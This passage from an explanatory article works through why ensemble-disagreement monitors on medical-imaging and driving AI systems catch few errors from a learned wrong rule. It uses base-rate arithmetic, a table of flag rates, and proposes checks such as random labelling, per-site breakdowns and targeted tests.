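The low share of bleeds illustrates a wider problem. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and its wrong rule causes 100 errors. A monitor flags 20% of these errors and 5% of the other 9,900 decisions. It raises 20 alarms for the wrong rule and 495 for other decisions, so only about 4% of its 515 alarms concern the wrong rule. Some of the other alarms may catch random errors, but the reviewer still has to find the 20 among them.

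The result depends on both rates, as these variations on the example show.

| Wrong-rule decisions flagged | Other decisions flagged | Alarms for the wrong rule | All alarms | Share for the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 515 | 4% |
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 575 | 14% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 119 | 17% |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 496 | 0.2% |

The last row describes a system that is more certain than usual when it applies its wrong rule. This can happen in an ensemble whose members have all learned the same shortcut. The system's flagged decisions are less likely than its unflagged ones to result from that rule, so sending the flagged decisions to a reviewer directs attention away from the problem.

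The absence of a flag isn't very reassuring in the original example either. The monitor leaves 9,485 decisions unflagged, and the wrong rule affects 80 of them, or 0.84%, compared with a risk of 1% before the monitor ran.

The same arithmetic applies to the brain-scan monitor, whose alarms were correct 35% of the time when the product was wrong on a fifth of the scans. If the product were wrong on 1% of scans and the monitor still flagged the same shares of wrong and correct results, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

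Fang and colleagues suggest also tracking agreement over weeks or months, since a change might reveal a drop in performance. This could work for a large shift that affects many cases. But in the example, a monitor that flags 5% of all decisions would raise about 500 alarms before the wrong rule started to matter and 515 afterwards. If the alarms are independent, the count typically varies by about 22 in either direction by chance, so nobody could reliably detect an increase of 15.

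### Checks that operators can add

The alarms can still help an operator choose which cases to label. An operator who has experts check all 515 flagged decisions will find 20 errors due to the wrong rule, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. But an operator who checks only flagged decisions will miss the other 80 errors and can't estimate from that sample how common they are.

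Operators should therefore label some decisions chosen at random, including those on which the system was confident. If one decision in a hundred is affected, an operator needs to label about 300 random decisions for a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision. The operator can then test similar inputs to see whether a rule caused the error.

Checking shifted inputs separately is usually more efficient. The Mayo Clinic's system sends an alert when a new scanner model appears, and that alert could trigger a check of the first scans from the machine against correct labels. When the change is less obvious, tests that measure how easily new models can learn to disagree could trigger the same check. The results should be broken down by hospital, scanner and department, because a combined score can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, as it did for the pneumonia networks.

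The experts should preferably give their labels before seeing the AI's answer. In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence strongly influences clinicians. If an expert tends to accept a confident answer, the labels will contain some of the errors they are supposed to reveal.

If someone can name two rules a system might have learned, a test can distinguish them. The pneumonia networks might have learned to "look for disease" or to "recognize the hospital". A test could use a sample from each hospital with the same proportion of pneumonia cases, so that recognizing the hospital no longer helps. For the car, a test could have a dummy cross away from a crosswalk, to distinguish "people cross at crosswalks" from "people cross anywhere". A few such trials can be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, such as the roughly 50,000 trips Uber's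 test cars had made along the route of the crash.

People who know the setting can suggest which wrong rules a model might have learned. Radiologists know that sicker patients often have portable X-rays, and Uber's operators knew about jaywalkers. Using such knowledge is one way to assess bias separately, as Jiménez and colleagues advise. They also recommend combining several uncertainty methods for safety-critical uses. The shared errors on brain scans suggest that at least one check should compare answers with the truth instead of with another model's answers.

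They also recommend reading an epistemic estimate as a lower bound. High disagreement can then justify a second look or a slower speed, but low disagreement should not lead operators to skip a check they would otherwise make. Fang and colleagues' monitor places unanimous answers in an "increased confidence" group. In their test, the product was wrong on 8.5% of unanimous answers, compared with 20% of all answers, so the label was accurate on average. But unanimous "no bleed" answers were wrong 12% of the time, and a radiologist who read those scans less carefully because all the models agreed could have missed the same bleeds.
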